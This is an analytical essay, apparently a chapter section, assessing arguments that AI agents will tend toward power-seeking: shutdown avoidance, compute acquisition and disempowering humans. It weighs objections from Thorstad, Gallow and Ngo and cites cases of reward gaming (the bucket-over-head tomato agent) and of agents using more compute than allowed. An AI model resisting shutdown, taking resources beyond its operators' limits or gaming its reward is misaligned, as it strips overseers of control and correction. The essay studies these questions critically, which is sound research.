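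### From useful to catastrophic

Bostrom infers that many agents will probably pursue whatever is useful for many goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that something can be useful for many goals without many agents pursuing it. Even if many agents do pursue it, they may not go so far as to permanently disempower humanity, as they would have to for the argument for catastrophe to hold. Thorstad would find money useful, for example, but would not rob a bank even with no risk of being caught, because other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law matter too.

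Thorstad also argues that the theorems don't show that the last claim follows from the first. Turner and colleagues show that agents tend to avoid shutdown. This tendency would make a hostile AI harder to stop, but it doesn't show that the AI would be hostile. For example, an agent that tries to put itself in a good position to achieve its goals might be trying to save whales.

A further objection is that counting the ways to shuffle a goal's rewards doesn't show how likely an agent is to acquire the shuffled versions. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives the values of a robber, but this doesn't mean that Thorstad could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list increases the number of arrangements that favour crime without making crime any more likely. An AI system with some capacity to learn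 values, trained in a reasonable environment, may likewise be unlikely to acquire most of the shuffled versions of its goal.

Thorstad uses a thought experiment called "Dreamland" to challenge the counting of states. He replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, where the agent only counts sheep and can never leave. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. Designers could then solve the problem of power-seeking by offering their agents a Dreamland. If that seems absurd because a sensible agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same, then the number of states is a poor guide to what agents want.

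Neither objection works against the result about compute, since it holds for each goal as it stands, without any shuffling. Dividing the world up differently can change how much compute helps, but not whether it helps. If the hall had ninety more empty rooms, a robot with one favourite room would still gain from going from two examinations to five, but the gain would fall from 0.30 to 0.03.

The bank example applies to compute as much as to money. An AI system might find more compute useful but not take it because it respects the limits its operators set. Tarsney accepts that if such aversions are possible, no goal is certain to appear in every agent. But he suggests that if we know nothing about an agent's values, we should consider an attraction to power as likely as an aversion, so the overall tendency would remain. Developers, however, know something about their systems and try to train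 this kind of restraint into them. The argument then depends on how well that training works, which none of these theorems covers.

How much harm compute-seeking does also depends on where the compute comes from. One agent's power needn't reduce anyone else's. In one of Tarsney's examples, friends are ordering a pizza, and each has complete control over the toppings because the others will all defer. An agent that rents idle machines may harm nobody, while Minsky's agent harms everyone by converting the planet into computers. Free compute would help both agents, so we can't infer from its usefulness which kind to expect.

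Gallow, whose work Thorstad discusses, also finds that highly intelligent agents may tend to preserve their options, but doubts that this gives them a reason to disempower people. Disempowering them could close off options, because the agent would have fewer others to interact with. People could also be valuable to an agent short of compute because they can do some of its thinking, though they would become less useful for this as the agent's own abilities grew.

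### Is the result trivial?

Gallow objects to simple definitions of power for a different reason. If "power" means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively at no cost, then of course it is useful. In a passage that Tarsney quotes, Gallow writes that "cost-free abilities are never instrumentally disvaluable", because of what "cost-free" means. By the same reasoning, one could say that free compute is never instrumentally disvaluable.

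Tarsney replies that the results about power are elementary but still informative. They imply that an agent may give something up or take a risk to gain power, and that in the strongest case it will always accept a small enough risk. They also bring several items on the informal lists, including survival, information and resources, under one idea. Tarsney grants that real choices almost never offer more power without some sacrifice, but compares the results to theorems about infinitely repeated games, which are useful even though no real game goes on forever.

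The claim that an agent would benefit from more compute can fairly be called trivial under the shared-program measure, which never falls when a machine gets faster. That criticism is less fair under the own-procedure measure, because a faster machine can lower it and the claim can therefore be false.

If power can mean having more options, its usefulness does not guarantee that an agent will choose it. Tarsney gives a case in which an agent can either take a fixed lottery over three outcomes or go on to choose between two other lotteries. The second path offers more power by one of Tarsney's definitions, because it includes a copy of the first lottery with two outcomes swapped. Yet an agent with randomly generated goals is equally likely to take either path, because the third outcome has the same probability in every lottery and the choice depends only on which of the other two the agent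 prefers.

### Do optimal policies describe real agents?

The AI researcher Richard Ngo raised a more basic objection in an online discussion with Turner, arguing that it was a mistake to study optimal policies at all. The arrangement of a person's neurons that would lead to the most descendants would probably include vast knowledge at birth, but this doesn't help anyone predict what people do. In a world as complicated as ours, finding the optimal policy would take infinite compute. Ngo compared such a policy to a cheat sheet, which resembles skill only in very simple cases.

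Turner answered that optimal agents are a simplified starting point, which researchers could understand before working towards realistic agents. Turner also offered a definition of power for the realistic case. It takes any algorithm that turns an environment and a reward function into a policy, and averages what the algorithm achieves over many reward functions. This is essentially the own-procedure measure.

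Turner thought that extending the shutdown result from optimal agents to real ones took little extra argument. The theorems show that staying on serves most goals better than being shut down. People can usually think of a plan that is better than being switched off, so he reasoned that a capable algorithm should be able to find one too.

Ngo remained sceptical, and also doubted that trained systems would have goals that resemble reward functions. Neural networks might be good at learning to follow rules but bad at learning to plan towards outcomes. In a note added later, Turner conceded that Ngo had been right about optimal policies, and that failing to listen had made Turner's own work much less useful. Turner still thinks the theorems are informative about goals that an agent represents internally and uses to plan.

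Turner's defence is reasonable for survival, where a perfect planner and a merely competent one usually want the same thing, but it doesn't work for compute. With evenly spread rewards and many rooms, a robot that can examine *k* of them falls short of the maximum by 1/(*k* + 1) on average. However large *k* gets, the robot would still gain from a faster processor. A theory that starts with the perfect planner therefore starts with the only agent that has nothing to gain from more compute.

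### Interpreting what agents do

Under the algorithm-based definition, whether most goals lead to power-seeking is partly a question about how particular systems behave. If an AI system used more compute or time than its operators had allowed, it might have done so because the extra resources helped with its task, because training had left it with a habit of using as much as it could get, or because a bug had kept its program running. Only the first explanation would be evidence for instrumental convergence.

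The explanations predict different behaviour. A system that uses compute as a means should take more of it for hard tasks than for easy ones, take less when the price rises, and stop when further reasoning no longer improves its answer. A habit from training would persist after the extra compute stopped being useful. A bug would probably not respond to difficulty or price.

Existing experiments show how easily a habit can be mistaken for a strategy. The agent in Salib's example kept collecting keys after it had enough, whereas a planner that wanted keys only for opening chests would have stopped. Thorstad describes a similar agent that learned to chop down trees as fast as it could where they were plentiful, then caused deforestation when researchers moved it to a new environment. Neither agent's resource gathering is good evidence of planning.

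In another of Thorstad's examples, an agent gives up its sight, which the informal lists treat as useful. Its designers wanted it to water tomatoes, but its reward depended on how few dry tomatoes it could see, so it learned to put a bucket over its head. Seeing more helps an agent achieve most goals, but it could lower this agent's reward by revealing dry tomatoes.

The coding agents in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that came to make several attempts at each repair are a harder case. The language model that wrote this change may well have expected it to improve the results, which would make the extra compute a means to an end. But the researchers had asked for better coding agents, and their tests could have favoured agents that used more compute even if the model had made the change for some other reason. To separate the two explanations, researchers could read what the model wrote when it proposed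 the change, or check whether it still proposes several attempts when each one is penalised.

Language models' statements about their intentions are weaker evidence. Thorstad asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It listed sensible strategies, and when Thorstad asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused on moral grounds. The model could recognize a terrible plan when someone described it, but this doesn't show what an agent would do if it found a less obvious plan by itself halfway through a long task. In Gema and colleagues' questionnaire about being switched off, longer reasoning moved two models' answers in opposite directions, so even if the answers reflect real goals, they don't all fit instrumental convergence.

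An agent's failure to seek power can also be hard to interpret. Turner and Tadepalli argued in 2022 that the learning agents of the time were harmless in this respect because they couldn't learn such complicated plans. DQN stays in the first room of Montezuma's Revenge because it can't find the way out, so we can't tell from this what it would do if it could. Inability becomes a less plausible explanation as agents get better at long tasks. If a capable agent knew how to get more compute and would clearly benefit from it, but still kept to its allowance, its restraint would be evidence that training can overcome the incentive.
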